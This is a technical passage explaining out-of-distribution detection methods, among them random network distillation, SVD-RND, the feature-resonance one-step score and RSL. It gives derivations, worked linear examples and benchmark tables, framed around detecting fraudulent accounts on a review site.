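Abu Zaid and colleagues propose replacing the network with a uniformly scaling flow, an invertible network that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. Training it by maximum likelihood minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - \log|\det J_\phi|,$$

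where $|\det J_\phi|$ is the stretching factor. The first term is the Deep SVDD loss and the second makes shrinking expensive. In 25 dimensions, making every output ten times smaller adds 25 log 10, or about 58, to the loss, and a complete collapse would cost infinitely much. Distance from the centre then ranks inputs by the density that the flow has learned. On the artificial data, this ranking followed the true density in up to 128 dimensions.

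Even a correct ranking of photographs by density can detect outliers poorly, as Glow's high densities for house numbers showed. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore applied flows to features from pretrained networks when they tested on photographs of industrial defects. Uniform scaling raised one detector's average AUROC from 72.5% to 90.8% but left another's at about 91%. The tests compared only flows, so they don't show how much uniform scaling would improve on Deep SVDD.

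### Random network distillation: a different target for each input

Collapse is tempting for Deep SVDD because all its targets are equal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used varied targets that also need no annotation. Random network distillation, or RND, starts with a target network $g$ that has random weights and never trains. A second network, the predictor $u$, learns to reproduce its outputs on the known data by minimizing

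$$\lVert u(x) - g(x)\rVert^2.$$

The same quantity, computed for a new input, serves as its OOD score, although Burda and colleagues designed it to reward game-playing programs for reaching unfamiliar situations.

A linear example shows why the error should be larger away from the training data. Let the target be $g(x) = x_1 + 0.7x_2$ and let the predictor start as $0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2$. If every known input has $x_2 = 0$, training corrects the coefficient of $x_1$ but leaves the coefficient of $x_2$ at $-0.3$. The remaining squared error is $(0.7 + 0.3)^2x_2^2 = x_2^2$, which is zero on the known inputs and 4 at the point (1, 2). However, the point (100, 0) also has zero error, even if it is far from every known input.

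Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a powerful training algorithm might copy the target network perfectly, leaving no error on any input. They trained predictors on images of zeros plus a varying number of images of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of its training examples rose, so the predictors had not copied the target on every input.

A prediction error can also be large because the target is random or because the predictor is too simple to express it. RND avoids both causes by using a deterministic target that the predictor can represent. Incomplete training can still leave errors on ID data. The scale of the inputs matters too, because the target network can't adapt to it. If the target network's outputs hardly vary, a nearly constant predictor will have a low error, so Burda and colleagues standardize each input dimension. The review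 site would have to standardize its columns too, since some count reviews and others hold fractions.

### What the remaining error measures

RND began as a practical trick, but later work connects it to Bayesian uncertainty. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution over possible functions, and uses the data to narrow it to a posterior. The posterior variance at an input measures how much the remaining functions differ there. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek and colleagues (2020) prove that estimates based on random targets never underestimate this uncertainty, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate.

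The first result is easiest to follow when the data contain no noise. A target function is drawn from the prior, and the predictor is given only the function's values at the known inputs. Given those values, the best possible prediction at a new input has an expected squared error equal to the posterior variance, so any actual predictor's expected error is at least that large. This expectation is an average over random targets, so the error on a single target can still be low by chance. Ciosek and colleagues also tested the estimates on image tasks and report that they outperformed deep ensembles at calibration and OOD detection. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starts and measure their disagreement.

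Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, show that when networks are infinitely wide and share an architecture, half of RND's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions. With a specially constructed target, the errors match a Bayesian posterior instead. In a small simulation with ten training points, the difference between RND and ensembles shrank as the networks got wider. But infinitely wide networks don't learn new features during training, and Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens in ordinary networks, which do.

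Neither result guarantees that OOD inputs get large errors. The uncertainty depends on the prior, which here comes from the architecture and its random weights. If random networks respond weakly to whatever makes an input OOD, even a conservative estimate can be small.

### Low errors on blurred images and house numbers

In *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, Choi and Chung (2019) found a clear failure of this kind in RND trained on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, it had lower errors on blurred photographs than on the originals. It also had lower errors on house numbers. The linear example suggests a reason. If ID inputs vary in $x_2$ but training has not fully corrected its coefficient, the error still grows with $x_2^2$. An input whose $x_2$ is unusually close to zero then gets a lower error than ordinary ID inputs, much as smooth images get high densities from Glow.

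Choi and Chung's remedy, SVD-RND, also trains the predictor on blurred copies of the ID images, with a different random network as the target for those copies. An input gets a low score only if the predictor's output matches that of the target network for sharp images. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. TinyImageNet contains small images from ImageNet, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. The tuned version used OOD validation data to choose the amount of blur, while the other used four preset levels.

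| ID data | OOD data | RND | SVD-RND, tuned | SVD-RND, preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 23.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 26.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 99.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 99.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 |

The improvement is large, and most of it remains without OOD examples, but it depends on the number of preset levels. With three levels instead of four, FPR95 for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10 rose from 12.0% to 25.5%. As with CSI's rotations, someone also had to know which alteration to use.

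Researchers still use RND, often on representations instead of raw inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies it to a robot's encoded observations to flag unfamiliar situations. Work on exploration has identified further weaknesses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that RND depends on how the random network is initialized and that its signal fades as the predictor learns to generalize. This fading is a problem for detection because longer training can also reduce the error on OOD inputs, and developers can't tell from the known data when to stop. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with a distribution of targets and reports more reliable exploration. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) argues that the error is a distance with no natural scale.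 This matters less for detection, since a developer can set the threshold on held-out ID inputs.

### What the choice of target changes

Deep SVDD's target is the same for every input, so a network with constant output can match it perfectly, and only restrictions on the network and the centre prevent this. RND's target varies with the input, so a constant output leaves error even without those restrictions. But the variation comes from random weights, so it provides no more information than a single centre does about which differences between inputs matter.

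In both methods, training controls the error only at the known inputs, and the network's design determines the error elsewhere. If a linear network matches its target exactly at two known inputs, it also has no error at their midpoint, whether the target is a fixed centre or another linear network. Networks with nonlinear layers can do better by producing an error there, but neither loss requires them to. Yang and colleagues also train a network to map known data toward an arbitrary vector, but they score each input by how much its representation moves during training instead of by the final error.

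## Scoring by movement toward an arbitrary target

Yang and colleagues score inputs during training by how far each output moves in a single step. On the review site, the developer would pick one random vector and train a small network to output it for every account known to be legitimate. The unchecked accounts aren't used in training, but their outputs also move because the network applies the same weights to every account. The farther an account's output moves, the more likely the account is to be legitimate.

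Yang and colleagues first noticed what they call feature resonance while training with the true classes on Squirrel and WikiCS. The known nodes of each class gathered around a common point, and unseen ID nodes followed them, while OOD nodes moved less. The effect persisted when they assigned the known nodes to classes at random and, on an artificial dataset, even when all the known examples had the same random target.

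### The loss and the score

The network can be a single linear layer. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the known ID inputs, $W$ the layer's weight matrix and $e$ the random target vector. Training minimizes

$$\ell(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W x_i - e\rVert^2.$$

If $W_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, the score of an unseen input $x$ at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t(x) = \lVert W_{t+1}x - W_t x\rVert.$$

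The detector flags $x$ as OOD if $\tau_t(x)$ falls below a threshold. Yang and colleagues test it only on graphs, but the formula contains no edges. Unless a graph network produced the features $x$, the score treats each node on its own, so it would work just as well on a plain list of accounts.

Computing the score takes two outputs, one before the step and one after. This is simpler than GradNorm, which needs a trained classifier and a gradient for each input it scores, while this method needs gradients only for the known inputs. Once the developer has chosen a step, the detector needs to store only the matrix $D = W_{t+1} - W_t$, since the score of any later input $x$ is $\lVert Dx\rVert$.

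### Why unseen ID inputs should move

The name comes from forced vibration, in which an object swings most strongly when pushed at its natural frequency. Yang and colleagues suppose that ID examples lie on a common manifold, roughly a smooth surface in feature space, so they respond together when training pushes on some of them. OOD examples lie on other surfaces and respond weakly. This is more an analogy than an explanation, since the method involves no frequency.

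Their algebra is more informative. With learning rate $a$, one step of gradient descent moves the output of $x$ by

$$W_{t+1}x - W_t x = \frac{2a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^\top x)\,(e - W_t x_i).$$

Each known input $x_i$ contributes its remaining error, $e - W_t x_i$, multiplied by its inner product with $x$. An unseen account that resembles the known accounts has large positive inner products with them, so the contributions add up. Yang and colleagues point out that $x$ appears only in the inner product and the target $e$ only in the error, and conclude that the target can be arbitrary.

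An inner product depends on the length of $x$ as well as its direction, so a long vector can move far without closely resembling any known input. The errors also change during training. A known input that the layer already fits well contributes almost nothing, so how far $x$ moves depends mostly on the other known inputs.

### The linear case in full

For a linear layer, the score at every step has an exact formula, worked out here from the update rule. Let $m$ be the mean of the known inputs and $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ their second-moment matrix, which holds the average products of the columns. The sum in the previous formula then becomes $R_t x$, where

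$$R_t = e\,m^\top - W_t S, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + 2a R_t.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $R_{t+1} = R_t(I - 2aS)$. Each step therefore multiplies $R$ by the same matrix, and $R_t = R_0(I-2aS)^t$. If the layer starts with all its weights at zero, $R_0 = e\,m^\top$, and the score is

$$\tau_t(x) = 2a\,\lVert e\rVert\,\big|\,m^\top (I - 2aS)^t x\,\big|.$$

In this setting, the target $e$ affects the scores only through its length. Doubling $e$ doubles every score, and changing its direction has no effect. All random targets therefore rank the inputs in the same order, so the choice of target is arbitrary, as claimed.

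The formula also shows that, at any given step, the detector only takes the absolute value of one weighted sum of the input's columns. At step 0 the weights are the known means. Each step then multiplies the weight in a given direction by $1 - 2a\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average square of the known data in that direction. With a small learning rate, the weights shrink fastest in directions where the known inputs have large values, so the score gradually shifts toward directions where they have small ones.

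This assumes that every step uses all the known data and plain gradient descent. An optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight would give a different formula.

### A worked example

Suppose the known inputs are (4, 0) and (0, 2), the learning rate is 0.05 and the target has length 1. The mean is (2, 1), and $S$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since $2a = 0.1$, each step multiplies the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, so

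$$\tau_t(x) = 0.1\,\big|\,2\cdot 0.2^t\,x_1 + 0.8^t\,x_2\,\big|.$$

The table gives the scores of unseen copies of the two known points and of two OOD points.

| Input | Source | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | ID | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| (0, 2) | ID | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.128 |
| (3, −1) | OOD | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| (8, 4) | OOD | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.320 |

The point (3, −1) moves less than both ID points only at step 1. At step 0 it moves farther than (0, 2), and at step 2 it moves farther than (4, 0). Its AUROC against the ID points is therefore 50% at step 0, 100% at step 1, and 50% from step 2 onward.

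The change comes from the errors left after step 0. That step takes the output for (4, 0) 80% of the way to the target but the output for (0, 2) only 20%, leaving errors of 0.2 and 0.8. Since (3, −1) has inner product 12 with (4, 0) and −2 with (0, 2), the contributions at step 1 are 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. These largely cancel, so the output for (3, −1) hardly moves.

The other OOD point, (8, 4), passes as ID at every step. It is four times the known mean, (2, 1), and the score grows in proportion to an input's length. At step 1, the mean would score 0.16, the same as the ID points, and (8, 4) scores four times that. Similarly, an account with four times the usual number of reviews, friends and photographs would look very legitimate.

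This example also contradicts Yang and colleagues' definition of resonance, under which any training objective and any model have some step at which unseen ID inputs move more than OOD inputs. Here, (8, 4) moves farther than both ID points at every step, so whether resonance occurs depends on the data.

Scaling all inputs to length 1, which greatly helped distance scores, solves only half the problem here. With scaled inputs, (3, −1) moves less than the ID points at every step, but (8, 4) still moves more because it points in the direction of the mean. Rejecting inputs that move unusually far would catch the unscaled (8, 4), as would scoring by the error left after training. After training converges, the squared error is 0 for both ID points, 0.56 for (3, −1) and 9 for (8, 4). The final error looks better here partly because two points in two dimensions allow a perfect fit, which real data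 rarely does.

Other graph detectors have trouble with long vectors too. Wang, Yang and colleagues find in *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection* that energy scores make systematic errors on long OOD representations because they mix the length of a node's representation with its direction. The detector in *Refining Norms* uses length as its signal but corrects it first, because typical lengths differ between classes of node and unusual neighbours can distort a node's length. It standardizes lengths across the graph and compares them with medians from a node's surroundings. The one-step score has no such correction.

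### Random starting weights and centred data

In practice, Yang and colleagues start from random weights, and then

$$\tau_t(x) = 2a\,\big\lVert (e\,m^\top - W_0 S)(I - 2aS)^t x\big\rVert.$$

The new term, $W_0S$, comes from the outputs that the layer happens to produce before training. Training has to remove these as well as move everything toward $e$. The ranking now depends on the direction of the target and the random seed, and the score can combine several weighted sums instead of one. If the starting weights have $k$ rows of independent entries with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared score over random starts is

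$$4a^2\Big(\lVert e\rVert^2\big(m^\top (I-2aS)^t x\big)^2 + k\sigma^2\,\lVert S(I-2aS)^t x\rVert^2\Big).$$

A long target makes the first term dominate, which restores the simple ranking, while a short target makes the ranking depend mostly on the random weights.

How the developer prepares the columns can matter more than the target. Developers commonly subtract each column's mean, which makes $m$ zero. If the weights then start at zero, the outputs don't move, because a linear layer with centred inputs and a constant target does best by outputting zero, which it already does. If the weights start at random values, the outputs move, but the target drops out of the formula. Adding a bias term doesn't solve this. A layer with a bias that starts from zero on centred data learns the target through the bias alone, so the output for every input moves by the same amount.

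So the developers of the review site should be cautious about standardizing the 25 columns, even though that was good advice for RND. Leaving the columns alone also causes a problem, because a column of raw counts would dominate the inner products while a column of fractions would hardly affect them. Dividing each column by its typical size without subtracting the mean would avoid both problems, but it would also fix each column's influence before anyone knows which columns reveal fraud.

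### True classes, random classes and a single vector

Yang and colleagues tested whether the target matters by comparing three versions on the two graphs with recorded classes. The first gives each true class its own target. These targets have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible, so three classes would have targets 120 degrees apart. The second also has several targets but assigns them to known nodes at random, and the third uses one random vector for all known nodes. The scores come from movement alone, without the classifier that the team later trains on them. All values are percentages.

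| Dataset | Target | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | True classes | 61.63 | 37.12 | 90.62 |
| Squirrel | Random classes | 61.44 | 37.39 | 90.62 |
| Squirrel | One random vector | 61.52 | 38.96 | 90.18 |
| WikiCS | True classes | 71.03 | 72.47 | 81.96 |
| WikiCS | Random classes | 73.64 | 74.13 | 69.25 |
| WikiCS | One random vector | 79.15 | 78.65 | 70.38 |

On Squirrel, the choice of target makes practically no difference to AUROC. On WikiCS, using the true classes gives the worst results on all three measures, and using the single vector gives an AUROC eight points higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that feature resonance is "label-independent", which is true in the sense that the effect appears without labels. But the eight-point gap is large, so the result does depend on the target once there is more than one.

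The linear case suggests why. With several targets, let $e_i$ be the target of known input $i$. Starting from zero weights, the score becomes

$$\tau_t(x) = 2a\,\lVert B(I-2aS)^t x\rVert, \qquad B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i x_i^\top.$$

Class targets that are spread out evenly add up to zero. If the classes are also equal in size, adding the same vector to every class mean leaves $B$ unchanged, so $B$ depends only on how the class means differ from one another. With a single target, it depends only on the overall mean. The single-target score therefore measures what the known classes share, which seems more relevant to whether an input is ID than what separates them.

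In the two-point example, suppose (4, 0) and (0, 2) belong to different classes with targets 1 and −1. At step 1 the ID points still score 0.16 each. But (3, −1), which the detector caught with a single target, now scores 0.20 and is missed, while (8, 4), which it missed before, now scores 0 and is caught. Changing the targets changes which OOD inputs the detector can catch, and neither choice is better for all of them.

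If random classes are equal in size and their targets add up to zero, the pulls on the known data nearly cancel, and $B$ is close to zero. Most of the movement then has to come from the term $W_0S$, as the layer unlearns its random starting outputs. If this happened on WikiCS, the targets contributed little to the good result for random classes.

The results cover only two graphs and are averages of five runs, with no measure of spread. Squirrel's classes are also ranges of page traffic, which give a detector little information about an article's content, so it is unsurprising that using them made no difference on that graph.

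### When in training the effect appears

A developer can compute the score at every step of training, but it separates ID from OOD nodes much better at some steps than at others. The separation was best in the middle of training on Amazon, Reddit, YelpChi and WikiCS, and early in training on Squirrel.

Yang and colleagues describe three stages of training. At first the model has not yet found a good direction, so its representations change chaotically. It then finds a direction that suits the ID examples, and resonance peaks. Finally the model overfits and resonance fades. They attribute the early peak on Squirrel to the dataset's rich features, 2,089 per node, which let the model find a good direction quickly.

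The worked example shows the same rise and fall without chaos or overfitting, since its weights start at zero, it has no noise, and its unseen inputs are identical to the known ones. The score peaks because the layer learns some directions faster than others, and the balance between them briefly happens to suit the OOD point. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation on Amazon if the layer is linear in the 25 features, since about 4,300 known accounts are plenty for fitting 25 coefficients per output. Different learning speeds could explain the result on Squirrel as well, because an early peak only requires the known data to have large values in the useful directions.

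Yang and colleagues compared the one-step score with the distance each output travels over a window of ten steps and with the total distance it travels over all of training, which doesn't depend on picking a step. The one-step score was best on most datasets, and the ten-step window came second. Detection got worse as the window widened, which they attribute to errors that accumulate over many steps.

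The preprint measures a whole trajectory in two ways. Its first definition adds up the changes as vectors, so backward movements cancel forward ones and only the distance from start to finish counts. In the experiments, it adds up the lengths of the steps. In the example, with unlimited training, both ID points travel a total distance of 1 and finish 1 away from where they started. The OOD point (3, −1) moves forward by 0.54 in the first two steps and then drifts back by 0.29, so it travels 0.83 but finishes only 0.25 from its start. Start-to-finish distance therefore separates it from the ID points about as clearly as the best single step does, while total length barely separates them.

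The comparison also favours the one-step score because that score uses the best of many steps, picked with the help of known OOD examples, while the total over the whole run involves no such selection.

Trajectories can also come from the network's layers instead of its training. UniGOD, a later detector for graphs from *Breaking One-Size-Fits-All* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), follows how each node's representation changes as the graph network processes it repeatedly. ID and OOD nodes take different paths, and UniGOD uses this difference to tell them apart.

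### Choosing the step with known OOD examples

Yang and colleagues keep the step with the highest AUROC on the binary validation set. Earlier detectors, including Gong and Sun's EnergyDef, also use such a set, so the comparison with EnergyDef is fair in this respect.

The method might not need many confirmed OOD examples. Choosing one number takes less information than training a fraud classifier, so an operator with a few confirmed frauds could use them to choose it. The choice would be noisy, however. With 20 frauds and a couple of thousand legitimate accounts, the AUROC of a worthless score typically differs from 50% by about 6.5 points, and the highest of many such AUROCs will overstate how well its score performs. Even with the roughly 120 banned users in the Reddit validation set, the typical error is 2.7 points.

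A larger problem is that the best step depends on the kind of OOD input. If we add a third OOD point, (−2, 4), to the example, it doesn't move at all at step 0, so the detector separates it perfectly from the ID points. At step 1 it scores 0.24, more than either ID point. A developer who validates only on points like (3, −1) would choose step 1 and miss (−2, 4) entirely. Validating only on points like (−2, 4) would lead them to choose step 0, which gets half the comparisons between (3, −1) and the ID points wrong.

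On the review site, (3, −1) might be last year's fraud and (−2, 4) next year's. The published experiments don't test such a change, because Yang and colleagues draw the OOD nodes for validation and testing at random from the same population. Their results show how well the score works when operators already have examples of the kind of fraud they need to detect.

A developer without OOD examples would have to choose the step from ID data alone. One possibility is the step at which held-out ID inputs move by the most similar amounts, since a few ID inputs with very small movements force the threshold down. In the example, this rule would choose step 1, where both ID points score 0.16. It would still miss (−2, 4) and (8, 4), and an example with two ID points is too small to test the rule. Stopping at a fixed fraction of training is simpler, but Squirrel's early peak shows that a fraction chosen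 on the other four graphs may not work for another graph.

### Results of the score alone

The next table compares the one-step score with EnergyDef on the preprint's five graphs. EnergyDef trains a graph network on known ID nodes and artificial OOD nodes. Yang and colleagues also train a classifier on inputs chosen by their score, but the table does not include that classifier's results.

| Dataset | AUROC, score alone | AUROC, EnergyDef | FPR95, score alone | FPR95, EnergyDef |
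|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 61.52 | 64.15 | 90.18 | 91.77 |
| WikiCS | 79.15 | 70.22 | 70.38 | 83.17 |
| YelpChi | 65.42 | 62.04 | 83.53 | 90.62 |
| Amazon | 87.43 | 86.57 | 19.56 | 32.43 |
| Reddit | 52.37 | 63.32 | 91.39 | 89.34 |

Averaged over the five graphs, AUROC is almost the same for the two methods, at 69.2% for the score and 69.3% for EnergyDef. The score does better on average FPR95, which is 6.5 points lower, and on average AUPR, which is 49.0% compared with 42.0% for EnergyDef.

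Yang and colleagues report an average FPR95 reduction of 10.93% in the preprint, compared with the best earlier methods. This is an average of relative reductions, and most of it comes from Amazon, where FPR95 fell by 40%. Without Amazon, the average is about 4%. Yang and colleagues extended the tests to thirteen graphs in the NeurIPS version, and an unofficial online summary of that version gives an average reduction of 9.70%. The WikiCS comparison of targets is the same in both versions.

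The Amazon dataset is the best case for the review site. When the detector accepted 95% of legitimate accounts, it also accepted about one in five fraudulent ones, while EnergyDef accepted about one in three. If the random starting weights were small compared with the target, this result came from little more than a single weighted sum of 25 columns, which would suggest that the fraud in this dataset is not very well hidden.

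The score failed on Reddit, where its AUROC of 52.37% was barely better than chance, even with the most favourable step selected on the validation set. The local outlier factor, which needs no OOD examples, reached 57.88%, and SSD's Mahalanobis distance reached 59.74%. Banned users apparently move about as far as ordinary ones. The update rule allows this because a user can have large inner products with the known users and still deserve a ban.

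Computing the score on one graphics card took between 3.7 and 5.8 seconds per graph, compared with 11 to 77 seconds for EnergyDef, an average reduction of 79.81%. The largest graph, YelpChi, has 45,954 nodes and took 5.41 seconds, only slightly longer than the 5.25 seconds for Squirrel, which has 5,201. Scoring every node at every step is fast because, with a linear layer, each step requires only a matrix product.

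## Training a detector with mixed and synthetic data

The one-step score comes from a layer trained only on accounts known to be legitimate. The review site also has thousands of unchecked accounts, some of them fraudulent. If the developer can find likely frauds among them, or invent plausible ones, a classifier can learn to separate ID from OOD inputs directly.

### Why a mixture can be enough

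The unchecked accounts are wild data, whose density $p_{\text{wild}}$ mixes the ID and OOD densities, with an unknown share $\pi$ of OOD examples. Suppose the developer labels every known account "ID" and every wild account "OOD", although most of the wild accounts are legitimate, and trains an ordinary two-class classifier. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier ranks inputs by the ratio

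$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} = 1 - \pi + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

This ratio rises with $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the best possible OOD score. The wrong labels therefore don't change the ranking, and the developer doesn't need to know $\pi$.

A weak signal is a problem when data is limited. If $\pi$ is 0.1 and some pattern of reviews is ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers, the ratio for that pattern is only 1.9, compared with 0.9 for a pattern that no fraudster shows. A filter that picks out likely frauds can strengthen the contrast. If 60% of the accounts it picks are fraudulent and the rest are a random sample of honest ones, the ratio for the first pattern rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4. In practice, the honest accounts it picks won't be a random sample. They will tend to be ones that look unusual, and the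 classifier will then learn to reject more accounts like them.

### SAL and other methods that need ID classes

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, built a method called SAL (Separate And Learn) on this idea. SAL first trains a classifier on labelled ID data and computes the average gradient of its loss on those data, $\bar\nabla$. For each wild input $x$, it computes the gradient again, using the predicted label $\hat y$ because the true one is unknown, and subtracts $\bar\nabla$. It then finds the unit vector $v$ along which these differences are largest overall and scores each input by

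$$\tau(x) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(x, \hat y) - \bar\nabla,\; v\big\rangle^2.$$

If most wild inputs have small differences such as (0.1, −0.1) and a few have differences near (2, 1), then $v$ points roughly along (2, 1). An input with difference (0.1, −0.1) scores about 0.002, and one with difference (2, 1) scores about 5. Unlike with the one-step score, a high score here indicates an OOD input. SAL sets a threshold that about 95% of ID inputs score below, treats the wild inputs above it as candidate outliers, and trains a second classifier to separate them from the known ID data.

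With CIFAR-100 as ID data, SAL reached an FPR95 of 1.88%, against 7.80% for WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from wild data. The filter was much less accurate than SAL as a whole. When the wild OOD images were textures, it missed 17% of them with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 30% with CIFAR-100. But it wrongly picked only 1.8% and 3.7% of the wild ID images, so the second classifier had fairly clean examples to learn from. Du and colleagues attribute the weaker result on CIFAR-100 to predicted labels, which are wrong more often when there are 100 classes.

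SAL can't filter the review site's accounts, because with a single class the cross-entropy gradient is zero for every input. Medix, a successor (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025), has the same problem because its gradients also come from a classifier trained on labelled ID classes. It takes the median of the wild gradients in each coordinate and repeatedly removes the inputs whose removal brings this median closest to the average ID gradient. The removed inputs become the OOD examples.

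Abbas and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an ideal version of the filter wrongly removes at most a share $\pi/(1-\pi)$ of the wild ID inputs, or 11% when $\pi$ is 0.1. The ideal filter removes exactly as many inputs as there are OOD inputs. A filter that removed the same number at random would also satisfy this limit, so this part of the theory provides no evidence for using medians.

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the simple two-class approach. It labels all wild data as an extra class, $K+1$, and trains one classifier on this class and the $K$ labelled ID classes. A wild ID input resembles known examples with a different label, so its loss stays high during training, while OOD inputs fit the extra class and their loss falls. LoD averages each wild input's loss over training and divides the averages into two groups with k-means, so it needs no threshold.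 Geng and colleagues present the method for labelled ID data, and its final stage also trains a $K$-class classifier, but the filtering step would still make sense with $K = 1$, where the classifier would have two classes, known and wild.

### EnergyDef and invented outliers

Gong and Sun's EnergyDef avoids ID classes by inventing OOD nodes. A graph network gives each node a number $E$, called its energy, and Langevin sampling uses the network to generate features for new nodes. The sampler starts from random features $\hat x^{(0)}$ and repeats the step

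$$\hat x^{(t+1)} = \hat x^{(t)} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla E\big(\hat x^{(t)}\big) + \epsilon.$$

The gradient moves the features towards lower values of $E$, the step size $\alpha$ controls how far they move, and the random noise $\epsilon$ keeps the generated nodes from all ending up in the same place. The network then trains to separate known ID nodes from the generated ones.

Using synthetic outliers removes the need to find real ones, but there are many more ways to differ from an honest account than there are kinds of fraud. The sampling step can produce an account with minus three reviews, and learning to reject such an account does little to help a detector catch fraudsters. Yang and colleagues similarly criticize EnergyDef because its synthetic nodes often fail to capture the features of real OOD nodes.

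### How RSL combines the two

Their own method, Resonance-based Separation and Learning (RSL), uses real wild nodes to guide the invention of synthetic ones:

1. It computes the one-step score of every wild node, at the training step chosen on the binary validation set.
2. It takes the $n$ wild nodes with the lowest scores as candidate OOD nodes.
3. It generates synthetic nodes, using the candidates as a guide.
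4. It trains a graph network to output 1 for known ID nodes and 0 for candidates and synthetic nodes.

The network in the last step combines a node's representations from all $K$ of its layers:

$$E(v) = w^\top \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, h_v^{(k)}.$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, and training sets the weights $w$ and $\beta_k$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns $E(v)$ into a probability that the node is ID, and the training loss is the two-class cross-entropy

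$$-\,y_v\log\sigma(E(v)) - (1-y_v)\log\big(1-\sigma(E(v))\big),$$

with $y_v = 1$ for known nodes and 0 for the others. The detector flags nodes with low $E$. Unlike the one-step score, $E$ depends on a node's neighbours as well as its own features.

For the synthetic nodes, RSL adds a pull towards the candidates to the Langevin step:

$$\hat x^{(t+1)} = \lambda\Big(\hat x^{(t)} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla E\big(\hat x^{(t)}\big) + \epsilon\Big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(\bar x_{\text{cand}} - \hat x^{(t)}\big).$$

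The vector $\bar x_{\text{cand}}$ is the mean of the candidates' features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between sampling and pull. Because $E$ is high for ID nodes, the gradient term moves synthetic nodes towards features that the network already scores as OOD. The pull is meant to keep these nodes realistic.

As printed, the formula does this imperfectly. If the gradient and noise are small, a synthetic node settles at half the candidates' mean, the solution of $\hat x = (2\lambda - 1)\hat x + (1-\lambda)\bar x_{\text{cand}}$. Suppose the site has two kinds of fraud, with candidates at (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), which resembles neither kind, and the formula pulls synthetic accounts to (1, 1). The halving may be an error in the printed formula that isn't in the software. Even a corrected formula would use only the candidates' mean, so it would work best when the OOD nodes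 form a single group.

### Results on the graphs

The table gives results, in per cent, for the full method and for a version trained only on known nodes and candidates, without synthetic nodes.

| Dataset | AUROC, no synthetic nodes | AUROC, full RSL | FPR95, no synthetic nodes | FPR95, full RSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 60.46 | 64.12 | 93.59 | 89.90 |
| WikiCS | 81.21 | 84.01 | 52.19 | 49.23 |
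| YelpChi | 65.15 | 66.11 | 81.84 | 80.45 |
| Amazon | 87.81 | 90.03 | 25.18 | 19.60 |
| Reddit | 61.36 | 64.83 | 89.43 | 85.49 |

Averaged over the five graphs, full RSL has an AUROC of 73.8%, while EnergyDef and the one-step score alone both have about 69%. RSL's average FPR95 is 64.9%, compared with 77.5% for EnergyDef and 71.0% for the score alone. The advantage varies widely between graphs. On Squirrel, RSL and EnergyDef have nearly the same AUROC (64.12% and 64.15%), and both accept about nine in ten OOD articles when they accept 95% of ID ones.

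The preprint's main result is an average FPR95 reduction of 18.51% compared with the best earlier methods. Like the preprint's figure for the score alone, this is an average of relative reductions. It matches a comparison with EnergyDef on four graphs and with GNNSafe on WikiCS. In percentage points, the average reduction across these five graphs is about 11. FPR95 fell by 27 points on WikiCS, 13 on Amazon, 10 on YelpChi, 4 on Reddit and 2 on Squirrel.

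On WikiCS, RSL outperformed GNNSafe even though GNNSafe had the true class labels and both used the same kind of graph network. RSL's AUROC was 84.01% against GNNSafe's 73.35%, and its FPR95 was 49.23% against 76.24%. Good detection on this graph therefore doesn't require labels. But the comparison doesn't show that labels are useless, because RSL also trains on wild nodes it has picked as likely outliers, while the basic form of GNNSafe trains only on ID data. A fairer test of the labels would add them to RSL or train GNNSafe on the same likely outliers.

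GNNSafe lets each node's score influence its neighbours' scores. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) points out that one extreme score can then distort those around it. The paper attributes these extreme values to the energy score, which has no upper or lower limit and can shift without affecting classification. It proposes a newer detector to reduce them, but the RSL preprint does not include a comparison with it.

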